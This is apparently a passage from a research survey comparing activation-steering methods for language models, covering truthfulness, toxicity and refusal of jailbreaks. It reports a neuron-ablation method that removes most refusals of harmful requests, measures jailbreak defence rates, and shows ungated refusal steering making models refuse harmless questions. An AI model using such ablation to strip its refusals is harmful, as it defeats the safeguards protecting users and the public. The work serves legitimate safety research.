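*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed Steering Target Atoms, which measures how much more active each feature is, on average, in safe answers than in unsafe ones, and how much more often it is active. The method keeps features that pass a threshold on both measures, multiplies each one's direction by its average difference in activity, and sums the results into one vector. It adds this vector to the residual stream at one layer, which can change every entry of the activation even though the method selects individual features.

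The test compared this vector with one from contrastive activation addition, scaled to the same length. The defence rate is the average share of safe responses on two sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful or toxic text. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Defence rate: unsteered | Contrastive activation addition | Steering Target Atoms | GSM8K: unsteered | Contrastive activation addition | Steering Target Atoms |
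|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 59.97% | 79.88% | 83.45% | 67.55% | 68.54% | 65.05% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 83.89% | 95.12% | 97.56% | 75.66% | 75.21% | 71.65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.08% | 70.74% | 72.23% | 43.97% | 44.35% | 39.35% |

Selecting features made all three models safer than the ordinary vector did, but it lowered their GSM8K scores by 2.5 to 4.6 points, while the ordinary vector never lowered them by more than half a point. A weaker version of the feature-selected vector might match the ordinary one on both safety and GSM8K, but the test used only one vector length. Most of the damage would not have shown up on MMLU, where accuracy fell by 1.8 points in one model and rose slightly in the other two.

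*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several layers. It links a feature in one layer to a feature in the next layer it covers if both are active on the same text and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. It keeps the 30 links most specific to the target behaviour, averages the directions of the linked features within each layer, and adds each average at the layer it came from. The similarity condition is meant to stop the additions from working against each other.

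CircuitSteer was the only method that measurably reduced the target behaviour while keeping perplexity acceptable in all eight combinations of two models and four datasets, but it had the largest reduction in only three. Inference-time intervention, for example, reduced the probability of anger in Gemma-2-2B's text by more than CircuitSteer did (0.230 against 0.135).

The definition of acceptable was also lenient about low perplexity, allowing it to fall to a hundredth of the unsteered value. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, CircuitSteer's text had 12% of the unsteered perplexity, and a drop that large usually means the text is repetitive. Strong steering lowered both models' scores by about 3 points on MMLU, and by 1.6 and 2.4 points on GSM8K.

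The evidence for steering several layers is mixed. In tests on sycophancy, only the full method gave usable text with Gemma-2-2B. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single-layer version reduced sycophancy more than the full method did (0.193 against 0.128) and changed perplexity less.

### Neurons

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) steers the model's own neurons, so it doesn't need a separately trained autoencoder. Its method, contrastive neuron attribution, records the activation of every feed-forward neuron at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts. It keeps the 0.1% of neurons whose average activation differs most between the two sets of prompts, after removing those that are highly active on nearly any prompt. It then multiplies the activations of the remaining neurons by a number m. Setting m to 0 switches the neurons off, which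 is a form of pruning, and setting it to 2 doubles their activations.

They switched off these neurons in eight instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Refusals of 100 harmful requests fell by more than half in six of the eight. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-7B, from 87% to 2%, and the smallest was in Qwen2.5-3B, from 90% to 58%. Fewer refusals did not always mean much more compliance. Harmfulness scores assigned by another language model rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models but only 6% for the Llama models.

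Base models, which have not been trained to refuse, also contain late-layer neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. Switching these neurons off changed the topic of the text but had no consistent effect on refusal. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing distinction into a refusal mechanism. They found most of the neurons in the last tenth of the layers, but their selection method may exaggerate this because activations, and the differences between them, tend to grow with depth.

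At full strength, contrastive neuron attribution kept text quality above 0.96 in every model and MMLU accuracy within one point on average, while the vector added by contrastive activation addition reduced quality to below 0.6 in six of the eight models and MMLU accuracy to near zero. However, full strength means different things for the two methods. Switching off a neuron can only reduce its activation to zero, whereas an added vector can be any length. At moderate strengths, the added vector reduced refusals by a similar amount, and quality fell sharply only beyond half strength.

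The quality score is also narrow. It measures only how rarely the text repeats itself, so fluent nonsense would score well. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, the team's own account of the work, reports that amplifying the neurons degrades quality. The good results therefore apply to switching neurons off and may not extend to neuron steering in general.

### From scaling selected elements to single dimensions

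Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, replaced the fixed vector of inference-time intervention with scaling, in a method called SADI:

A′ = A + δ(A ⊙ M)

The mask M is 1 for the K elements with the largest average difference between correct and incorrect answers and 0 for the rest. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so the method multiplies the selected elements by 1 + δ and leaves the others unchanged. Each change is proportional to the existing activation, so its size depends on the input.

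SADI's accuracy depended heavily on which elements it scaled. Across seven multiple-choice tasks, LLaMA2-7B-Chat averaged 64.9% accuracy without steering and 68.4% with contrastive activation addition. SADI reached 70.1% when it scaled attention heads, but 67.2% with neurons and 66.1% with entries of the residual stream. On a story-completion task, scaling residual-stream entries lowered accuracy from 65% to 56%.

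Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, took the idea down to single dimensions. Their method, AUSteer, starts from the fact that a matrix multiplication is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns:

y = Wx = Σ xᵢW₍:,ᵢ₎

Here xᵢ is dimension i of the input and W₍:,ᵢ₎ is column i of the matrix, which they call an atomic unit. For example, let W have the columns (1, 0) and (2, 3), and let x = (4, 1). Then

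y = 4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (2, 3) = (6, 3)

Doubling the second dimension of x gives (8, 6). Steering one dimension therefore means changing the weight of one column, and both outputs change.

The example also shows why the number of steered activations can be misleading. When AUSteer steers one dimension of an attention head, the head's output matrix multiplies a whole column by the change and adds the result to the residual stream, which usually changes all 4,096 entries. Steering 100 dimensions limits the directions in which the residual stream can move, but still affects entries throughout the stream.

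### The single-dimension experiment

Feng and colleagues first tested whether the dimensions within one attention head do different things. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and the seventh head in layer 27 of LLaMA2-7B-Chat. They steered every fourth dimension separately, 32 in all.

| What they steered | Accuracy on BoolQ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.52% |
| The whole head, with inference-time intervention | 71.56% |
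| The whole head, with SADI | 73.70% |
| Dimension 84 only | 74.53% |

Steering some dimensions raised accuracy, and steering others lowered it. Steering four helpful dimensions together worked better than steering dimension 84 alone, and adding two harmful ones to the four reduced accuracy. On a sample question whose answer was "yes", dimension 84 made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely, while two other dimensions promoted irrelevant or wrong words. Part of the gain might therefore come from making "yes" more likely in general, which would help if the unsteered model outputs "no" too often.

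The best dimension seems to have been chosen on the same questions used to score it. The paper describes no separate set for the choice, and the unsteered accuracy is identical to that on the full test set of 3,270 questions. Picking the best of 32 candidates this way inflates the result. The lead over SADI is 0.83 points, or 27 questions, and could be due to this selection. The gain over the unsteered model is about 131 questions, which is too large to be luck.

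The other two methods were also limited to one head in this experiment. When they could steer several heads, inference-time intervention reached 74.10% on BoolQ and SADI 74.35%, almost the same as dimension 84 alone. So while the experiment is good evidence that dimensions within a head differ, it is weak evidence that steering one dimension works better than steering many.

### How AUSteer chooses and scales dimensions

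AUSteer needs a way to find useful dimensions without trying them one by one. For contrastive pair j, it defines the activation momentum of dimension i as

mᵢʲ = xᵢʲ(positive) − xᵢʲ(negative)

It then counts the share of pairs in which the momentum is above zero, rᵢ⁺, and the share in which it is below zero, rᵢ⁻. The discriminative score is the larger of the two:

sᵢ = max(rᵢ⁺, rᵢ⁻)

AUSteer ranks all dimensions in all layers by this score and steers the top k. Counting signs puts every layer on the same scale, whereas raw differences would favour the later layers. But a tiny, consistent difference scores as highly as a large one, and the score does not measure how strongly the output responds to the dimension.

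The update is

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + γᵢxᵢ

where γᵢ = αrᵢ⁺ if rᵢ⁺ is the larger share, and γᵢ = −αrᵢ⁻ otherwise. The global strength α is the same for all dimensions, so the more consistent ones get a stronger push. Suppose a dimension is higher in the positive text in three of four pairs, so that rᵢ⁺ = 0.75. With α = 2, γᵢ is 1.5 and an activation of 2 becomes 5.

Feng and colleagues say that this scaling preserves the sign of the activation, but this is true only when γᵢ is above −1. They chose strengths between 8 and 100, and the larger share is normally at least a half, so γᵢ is −4 or lower for any dimension the method is meant to suppress. An activation of 2 then becomes −6 or lower.

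Scaling can also move a dimension in the wrong direction. If a dimension is −1 for correct answers and −2 for incorrect ones, its momentum is positive, but multiplying it by a number above 1 moves it further from −1. The search over k and α may hide such failures by rejecting settings that perform badly.

### AUSteer's results

The main comparison covers BoolQ, two tests of common sense and two sets of arithmetic problems. AUSteer steers at most 100 dimensions, either in attention heads or in feed-forward blocks. The table gives average accuracy.

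| Model | Unsteered | Inference-time intervention | Contrastive activation addition | SADI | AUSteer, heads | AUSteer, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.01% | 58.97% | 58.47% | 59.49% | 59.64% | 61.34% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 78.21% | 81.17% | 81.11% | 82.05% | 82.83% | 83.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.64% | 80.16% | 80.63% | 80.80% | 83.21% | 81.50% |

The better version of AUSteer beats SADI by about 2 points in each model, but the comparison included only SADI's attention-head version. In SADI's original tests on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the residual-stream version scored 76.25% on BoolQ and the neuron version scored 82.20% on COPA, one of the common-sense tests. AUSteer's best scores on these two tasks are 76.27% and 82.80%, so its lead on them nearly disappears when each method's best version for each task is compared.

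The paper lists no validation questions for its full search over k and α, so that search may have used test questions. But a quick search on 100 validation examples gave nearly the same average for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, 61.03%, so tuning on test questions would explain little of the gain.

Feng and colleagues also replaced parts of the method one at a time in Gemma2-9B-it. Choosing dimensions at random lowered accuracy by 4.88 points, to just above the unsteered level. Choosing them by raw activation difference, as SADI does, lowered it by only 0.84 points. Using a fixed vector instead of scaling lowered it by 1.91 points, and giving all dimensions equal strength lowered it by 0.92. Choosing dimensions that relate to the task clearly matters, while counting signs is a small improvement on measuring differences.

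Steering more dimensions made AUSteer worse. On COPA, LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 82.8% with fewer than 100 dimensions steered, 77.2% with 200, and 70.8% with 1,000, the same as without steering. Contrastive activation addition changes all 4,096 dimensions of a layer, yet it reached 75.2%. The decline shows that AUSteer's scaling works badly on many dimensions at once, but other steering methods may not have this problem.

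### AUSteer in an independent test

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AUSteer in SteerScope, a suite covering 23 methods, and found almost no effect. The task was to make a model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions, rated from 0 to 2 as in Wu and colleagues' tests. Across 50 concepts, AUSteer lowered the concept rating by 0.008 in Gemma-2-2B-it and 0.009 in Gemma-2-9B-it, while a plain difference of means raised it by 0.314 and 0.457. On an overall score that also counts relevance and fluency, AUSteer did slightly worse in both models than a control vector built from randomly labelled examples.

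A likely explanation for the disagreement is the difference in tasks. The choice of model cannot explain it, since Feng and colleagues also used Gemma-2-9B-it. In a multiple-choice question, the correct answer is already one of the options, and scaling can strengthen whatever in the activations favours it. By contrast, an instruction about cooking may produce almost no activity related to sailing. Scaling that activity would leave it close to zero, whereas adding a vector can introduce new activity.

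The settings also differed. Yang and colleagues always steered ten dimensions and used one strength for all concepts, while the original study tuned both settings for each task and used between 2 and 100 dimensions. SteerScope also supplied only 72 contrastive pairs per concept, against 700 to 1,000 per task in the original. More tuning or data might have helped, but a score this close to zero suggests that AUSteer can improve answers on narrow tasks but is not a general replacement for adding a vector.

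### Whether steering fewer units is more precise

A method's effect on behaviour outside the target is a better test of how intrusive it is than the count of numbers it changes, which researchers often rely on when they call narrow methods less intrusive. The studies tested only some of these outside effects.

| Method | What it changes | Main measures besides the target effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention | Selected heads | Informativeness, and changes in predictions on web text |
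| LocUS | Part of each selected head | MMLU, perplexity |
| Steering Target Atoms | The residual stream at one layer | MMLU, GSM8K, fluency |
| CircuitSteer | The residual stream at several layers | MMLU, GSM8K, perplexity |
| Contrastive neuron attribution | 0.1% of feed-forward neurons | MMLU, repetition |
| AUSteer | At most 100 dimensions | Human ratings of text quality |

None of these measures covers social bias, or whether a model made safer also refuses harmless requests. AUSteer has the least evidence on side effects, although it makes the strongest claim about steering less. Its accuracy figures all come from tasks it was tuned to improve, so they don't measure, for example, how steering for BoolQ affects arithmetic.

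Reliance on MMLU is also a weakness. Each question requires only a one-letter answer, so a model can keep its score while losing the ability to carry out several steps in a row. Steering Target Atoms had roughly this effect on Llama-3.1-8B, raising MMLU accuracy by 0.2 points and lowering GSM8K accuracy by 4.6 points.

A fair comparison would also tune each method to the same target effect before measuring side effects. Otherwise, a method can seem to have few side effects only because it barely changes the model. These studies instead matched vector length or nominal strength, or increased each method's strength up to a perplexity limit. In SteerScope, AUSteer lowered the relevance of Gemma-2-2B-it's answers by just 0.003 on a two-point scale, but it did not make the model mention the concept any more often.

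## Deciding which inputs and tokens to steer

Even a vector confined to a few heads or neurons usually acts on every request, including those that don't need steering. To measure the damage this can do, Sheng, Shen and colleagues added a refusal vector to the activations for every prompt in three models (*AlphaSteer*, 2025). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) that failed rose from 48% to 100%, but the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding questions the model answered fell from 92% to 4%. Gemma-2-9B-IT went from solving 79% of GSM8K problems to solving none.

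A gate limits this damage by making the strength depend on the activation:

h′ = h + λ g(h) v

The model runs normally when g(h) is 0, and the full vector applies when it is 1. In ordinary steering, g(h) is always 1. Some gates are set to 0 or 1 once per prompt, while others compute a new value for every token.

### CAST: a switch for the whole prompt

Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, uses two vectors. One is an ordinary steering vector v, here for refusal. The other is a condition vector c, which serves only to recognise the kind of input. CAST projects the activation onto c,

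proj(h) = (c·h / c·c) c

and computes the cosine similarity between h and this projection. The gate is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. With c = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 opens the gate. For h = (1, 4) the similarity is only 0.24 and the gate stays closed. In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a tanh function before comparing it with h.

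To build a condition vector for harmfulness, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt, centred them and took the first principal component. They then searched over layers, thresholds and both directions of comparison for the combination that best separated the two sets. In Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048. The condition vector therefore helps to separate harmful from harmless prompts, but the harmful ones need not have the higher similarity.

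On new prompts, CAST raised refusals of harmful requests from 45.8% to 90.7% in Qwen 1.5 Chat and from 19.3% to 83.3% in Hermes 2 Pro. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 2.2 and 1.4 points. Applying the same refusal vector without a gate made the models refuse far more requests of both kinds.

Conditions can also form rules. For example, joining two with "or" makes a model refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. Reversing the comparison in a condition makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which could suit a health assistant. This restriction worked better for subjects that differ greatly from the rest. A model restricted to hate speech refused other prompts more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions.

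CAST's official code checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt, according to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which compared its method with CAST. This keeps the added computation low, but harmful content that first appears in the response cannot trigger steering.

### AlphaSteer: a matrix that ignores benign activations

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It multiplies the activation by a learned matrix Δ and adds the result:

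h′ = h + λΔh

The matrix should turn a harmful prompt's activation into the refusal vector r and a benign one into zero. If the columns of H_b are activations from benign prompts, the second requirement is

ΔH_b = 0

Every row of Δ must then be orthogonal to every benign activation. The directions with this property form the null space of the benign data. AlphaSteer finds this space by taking the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ whose eigenvalue is zero, and builds a projection P that keeps only the part of an activation that lies in it. Writing Δ as Δ̃P satisfies the constraint for any Δ̃, because PH_b is zero.

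For example, suppose activations have three numbers and the benign ones are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Then

H_bH_bᵀ = [5 5 0; 5 10 0; 0 0 0]

where semicolons separate the rows. Its only eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is (0, 0, 1), so P keeps the third number and sets the others to zero. A harmful activation (2, 1, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2), and Δ̃ has to map this to r. If r = (1, −1, 0), the result for any activation (x, y, z) is

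Δh = (z/2) × (1, −1, 0)

Both benign activations produce zero and the harmful one produces r. An activation with z = 1 would produce half of r, even if it came from a harmless prompt of a kind missing from the sample, and a harmful prompt whose activation has z = 0 would produce zero.

With many harmful prompts there is usually no exact solution, so AlphaSteer chooses Δ̃ to minimise

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + μ‖Δ̃P‖²

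Here H_m holds the harmful activations, every column of R is r, and μ sets the penalty on large entries. Because every target is r, the solution has the form Δh = (w·h)r for some vector w. AlphaSteer is therefore a gated method with a fixed vector and a linear gate, g(h) = w·h, which can take values above 1 or below 0.

A large sample of real activations varies at least slightly in every direction, so no eigenvalue is exactly zero. AlphaSteer treats the smallest eigenvalues, up to a chosen percentage, as zero, so steering moves benign activations a little. Raising the percentage makes it easier to fit the harmful prompts but protects benign ones less.

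Sheng and colleagues compared the methods on seven kinds of jailbreak. Their utility score averages results on harmless questions that sound dangerous, an instruction-following test, and two sets of math problems (MATH and GSM8K).

| Model | Jailbreaks defended: unsteered | Ungated vector | CAST | AlphaSteer | Utility: unsteered | Ungated vector | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
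| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 100% | 80.6% | 91.9% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 30.2 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 100% | 67.3% | 97.3% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 30.1 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% | 99.4% | 73.0% | 98.2% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 25.3 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the defence and lost less than two points of utility. With CAST, all three models scored zero on both sets of mathematics problems, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to its gate misclassifying mathematics as harmful. The gate probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Llama still solved 37% of the MATH problems when AlphaSteer's refusal vector was applied to every prompt. The vector or strength used for CAST must also have been more disruptive.

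Besides refusal, the null-space constraint can be used to make a model withhold particular facts it has memorised, as *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does. It uses questions about other facts in place of benign prompts, and its vector points from the activation for the memorised answer towards the activation for "I don't know".

### DSAS: a separate strength for each token

A gate that opens for a whole prompt still steers many tokens unrelated to the behaviour. Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), by Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), computes a value between 0 and 1 for each token at each steered layer:

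g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

h′ = (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h)

T can be any steering method. If it adds λv, the second line reduces to h + λg(h)v.

DSAS uses three sets of 32 sentences each. The source set shows the unwanted behaviour, the target set shows what should replace it, and the control set contains text that steering should leave alone. The target and control sets can both be ordinary polite text if the aim is to reduce toxicity. They must differ if the target behaviour is narrow, such as refusal, because otherwise DSAS would protect only refusals from steering.

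The gate is a logistic regression that separates source from control activations. Individual tokens have no toxicity labels, so training uses each sentence's average activation, reduced to five principal components to limit overfitting. During generation, the same function runs on each token. If the two sets are hard to separate, its output stays near 0.5, which amounts to ordinary steering at half strength. Users can instead skip steering at layers where the classifier is inaccurate.

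Many steering comparisons test methods at unequal strengths. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test by varying the strength of every method and plotting toxicity against the damage to perplexity and MMLU. The table shows the lowest toxicity each method reached with perplexity at most 5% above the unsteered level and MMLU accuracy at most 3% below it. LinEAS is a form of activation transport that fits all layers jointly.

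| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| The same with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| Inference-time intervention | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| The same with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| The same with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
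| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |

DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine combinations. A gate makes this possible by allowing stronger steering where it is needed, with the same side effects elsewhere. CAST did badly in Gemma, where perplexity and MMLU accuracy also stayed almost exactly at their unsteered levels, as would happen if CAST's gate rarely opened.

A gate does not improve the output when steering is applied. In one demonstration, researchers steered a model away from bananas. Without a gate, contrastive activation addition turned the continuation of a fairy tale into a discussion of programming, whereas the tale continued normally with DSAS as the gate. But when given a sentence about a monkey eating bananas, the gated model avoided bananas and wrote that the monkey lived in a text file.

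*GAPS* (2026) computes a gate for each entry of the activation at each generated token. It steers an entry only if its current value fits the unwanted concept better than the desired one. Toxicity in Gemma-3 fell from 6.52% to 0.48% at a matched loss of capability. Most of the drop came from this check on current values, and less came from choosing in advance which entries carry the concept.

### Copying how a prompt acts on each token

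Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, learn the gate from the effect of a prompt. They have a model generate a response with an instruction such as "be sycophantic" in the prompt, then run it on the same response without the instruction. The difference between the two activations at each token shows the instruction's effect there. In Llama-3.2-3B, this difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token.

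Their method, prompt steering replacement, uses the gate

g(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

and learns w, b and v together. One version of the training minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produced. Another maximises the probability of the prompted response and ignores the activations in between. Only coherent responses that show the behaviour go into the training data, so the method learns from the prompt's successes.

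The gate helped more with some behaviours than others. For personality traits, steering one layer with a gate scored 10 to 12 points higher than using a constant vector trained the same way, at equal coherence. The advantage fell below one point when both methods steered every layer. For formatting instructions, a constant vector at one layer produced the right format in 11% to 19% of responses. A gate raised this to 55% to 66% but lowered coherence by 1 to 5 points. On AxBench, which tests whether a model brings a concept into its answers, the best constant and gated vectors for one layer of Gemma-2-9B scored almost the same (0.903 and 0.900).

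The difference is probably because a format often depends on a few particular tokens, while a topic or attitude can enter a response almost anywhere. Later layers also compensate for some of the crudeness of constant steering. At the steered layer, a constant vector left activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, but a few layers later the steered activations were closer than the unsteered ones.

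The method uses one direction per layer, which cannot capture all the detail in some instructions. Five of the twelve types of formatting instruction take an argument, such as the number of sections, and a single vector for "multiple sections" does not specify whether to write two or three.

### Steering tokens at random

Part of the benefit of token-level gates may come from steering fewer tokens. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that ignores the activation and steers each token independently with probability p. The steering vector comes from sparse-autoencoder features.

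In LLaMA-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Making text more fearful or sad required steering more tokens, and steering 70% gave over 75% of the full effect. In Gemma-2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. A variant that randomly decided once per text whether to steer, and then steered only the first 32 or 64 tokens, was weaker, partly because some texts received no steering.

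These comparisons used the same strength at every value of p, so steering half the tokens also halved the total amount of steering. Steering every token more weakly might have worked as well. The best strength rose as p fell, which suggests that the total amount matters. Random steering also doesn't protect ordinary requests, since the gate steers them just as often. It may be most useful as a baseline, because a learned gate should do better than a random one that steers the same share of tokens.

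### The two errors a gate can make

For a yes-or-no gate, the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that open it, and the miss rate is the share of relevant inputs that do not. For a graded gate, the equivalent measures are the average size of the change λg(h)v on benign inputs and on relevant inputs.

The model's behaviour alone is not enough to work out these rates. After steering with CAST, Qwen 1.5 Chat still complied with about 9% of harmful requests, either because the gate stayed closed or because the vector was too weak. Recording the gate's value for each prompt would show which was the cause. Comparing the results with ungated steering at the same strength also helps, because if the model refuses a harmful prompt only without the gate, the gate missed that prompt.

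Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. Lee and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, as did *PatchBench* (2026) when it reimplemented CAST:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful prompts that open the gate, FP the number of harmless prompts that open it, and FN the number of harmful prompts that do not. False positives and false negatives have equal weight, which is reasonable only if they matter equally and the validation data resembles real use.

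Suppose a gate opens on 90% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. In a test with 1,000 of each, 900 of the 920 openings are correct. In 100,000 real requests of which 100 are harmful, it opens correctly 90 times and wrongly 1,998 times, so about 96% of the requests it steers are harmless. The gate in *GAPS* has the same problem because it treats the unwanted and desired concepts as equally likely. *GAPS* suggests lowering the probability assigned to the unwanted concept where most inputs are benign.

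Inputs unlike the training data are harder to handle because there may be no threshold that works for all of them. In Sheng and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-7B, CAST scored zero on mathematics and defended against only 25% of attempts with AIM, a ready-made jailbreak prompt, the same share as the unsteered model. If its gate was opening on mathematics and staying closed on AIM, moving the threshold to correct one error would not have corrected the other. AlphaSteer's guarantee has a similar limit, as it covers only combinations of the benign activations in its sample. In Llama, AlphaSteer stopped 63% of attacks written in cipher, while the ungated vector stopped all of them.

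One response is to steer less on unfamiliar prompts. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) adds a "support gate" that weakens steering as the prompt's activation moves away from a set of reference prompts. With TruthfulQA as the reference, the average gate value was about 85% on TruthfulQA, at most 7% on GSM8K and almost zero on MMLU. It was only 25% to 31% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions where steering for truthfulness might have been useful. The gate is a sensible default if unnecessary steering is the greater danger, but a poor one for defending against jailbreaks, since attackers look for unfamiliar prompts.

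DSAS trains its gates on unsteered text, but in use, the gates at later layers receive activations that steering at earlier layers has already changed. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained the gates and steering together, so that the gates learned from steered activations. The results were similar overall, so this mismatch seems to matter little in practice.

### Matching the vector to the input

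The gates above change how strongly a method steers, but different inputs may also need steering in different directions. *SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) computes one vector for each category of harm, such as hate speech or physical harm. Each vector is the mean activation on safe text minus the mean activation on unsafe text in that category. An optional step discards the shorter half of the individual differences between safe and unsafe activations, on the grounds that they carry little information about harm. The aim is to give a safe answer that stays on topic, for example when a refusal from a video-game character would break the scene.

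Steering Llama-3-8B with these vectors reduced the rate of unsafe responses from between 80% and 92.5% to zero in all three categories tested. The effect on coherence depended on the safe text. When that text consisted of harmless versions of the harmful questions, coherence fell by about 1 point on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4. When it consisted of unrelated everyday instructions, coherence rose by 0.8 for adult content and fell by 0.2 and 0.5 for the other two categories. The test prompts were already sorted by category, but a deployed system would have to identify the category itself, so it could apply the wrong vector or steer when it should not.

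K-Steering, from Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, has no stored vectors. It trains a small neural network to recognise several attributes, such as conversational tones, from an activation. To steer, it computes

L = (average score of attributes to avoid) − (average score of attributes wanted)

h′ = h − α∇L

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the wanted attributes more probable according to the classifier. The gradient of a non-linear classifier depends on h, whereas that of a linear classifier would be the same everywhere and the method would reduce to adding a fixed vector. A single non-linear classifier can also handle any combination of attributes.

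K-Steering beat contrastive activation addition in 14 of 15 comparisons, but the results were scored by a second classifier of the same design as the one K-Steering uses, which may favour K-Steering. A language model asked to judge the text picked the same winner as the classifier in 10 of 15 cases, but in only 4 of 9 outside the OLMo model. These were also the cases in which the classifier had found the largest differences. When steering three attributes at once, every method raised the classifier's probabilities by less than 0.1. When both methods steered all layers, neither was clearly better.

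*IDEEA* (2026) is simpler and needs no training. It groups activations into clusters, each with its own direction, and uses the direction most closely aligned with the current input. Inference-time intervention made Llama 2 7B refuse to answer 31% of questions testing truthfulness, which is truthful but uninformative. IDEEA avoided this problem. *FineSteer* (2026) uses a gate to select which inputs to steer, then constructs a vector for each one.

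## FineSteer: a gate and a vector made for each query

Weng, Zhang and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, presented *FineSteer* in July 2026 at ACL, a major conference on language processing. They tested it on two tasks, answering questions truthfully and resisting jailbreaks. The update is

h′ = h + λ g(q) v(q)

where q is the query's own activation at the steered layer, taken at its last token or averaged over all its tokens. The gate g(q) and the vector v(q) depend only on the query. FineSteer computes them once and makes the same change at every token, so it is fine-grained across queries but not within a response.

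### TruthFlow and the case for separate vectors

FineSteer's idea of a separate vector for each query has a direct predecessor in *TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a method for making answers more truthful. Wang, Cao and colleagues appended a correct and an incorrect answer to each question in a set and compared the average activations at layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-chat. The differences roughly followed a common trend, but many departed from it, and some pointed the opposite way. This suggests that one direction is not enough, but it doesn't prove it, because the comparison used a two-dimensional plot, which leaves out most of the variation.

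TruthFlow learns to predict the difference d between the two answers' activations from the query's activation q. It uses flow matching, a technique that image generators also use. In training, it picks a random t between 0 and 1, forms the blend

z = td + (1 − t)q

and trains a network to output d − q when given t and z. For example, if q = (1, 0) and d = (0, 2), the halfway blend is (0.5, 1) and the correct output is (−1, 2). To steer, TruthFlow starts from a new query's activation and follows the network's outputs in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1. The end point is its estimate of d. It keeps only the part of this estimate that lies along the 10 to 20 main directions of the training differences, then adds the result to every token at one layer.

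Wang and colleagues trained TruthFlow on half of TruthfulQA and tested it on the other 409 questions. It raised Llama-3-8B's share of truthful answers from 52.3% to 64.8%, while inference-time intervention reached 54.5%. For example, the unsteered model answered that Georgia produces the most peaches of any US state, and the steered model answered California. Gemma-2-9B lost about half of its gain without the final restriction to the main directions, apparently because much of what the network predicts for a query is noise.

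The benefit did not carry over to other factual questions. On three more question sets, TruthFlow raised Llama-3-8B's truthfulness by less than one point each, while inference-time intervention lowered it by 5 to 11 points. Wang and colleagues reduced TruthFlow's strength from 4.3 to between 0.5 and 1.5 for these sets, which may explain why truthfulness changed so little with TruthFlow.

FineSteer has the same training target as TruthFlow, the difference between a good and a bad response. It replaces TruthFlow's flow network with a simpler mixture of directions and adds a gate.

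### Measuring whether a query needs steering

The gate starts from a sample of queries that need steering, such as harmful prompts. FineSteer averages their activations to get μ, subtracts μ from each activation and computes the principal components of the results. The first few components, which become the columns of a matrix V, are the directions in which these queries differ most from one another. For a new query, FineSteer computes the subspace energy ratio:

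s = ‖Vᵀ(q − μ)‖² / ‖q − μ‖²

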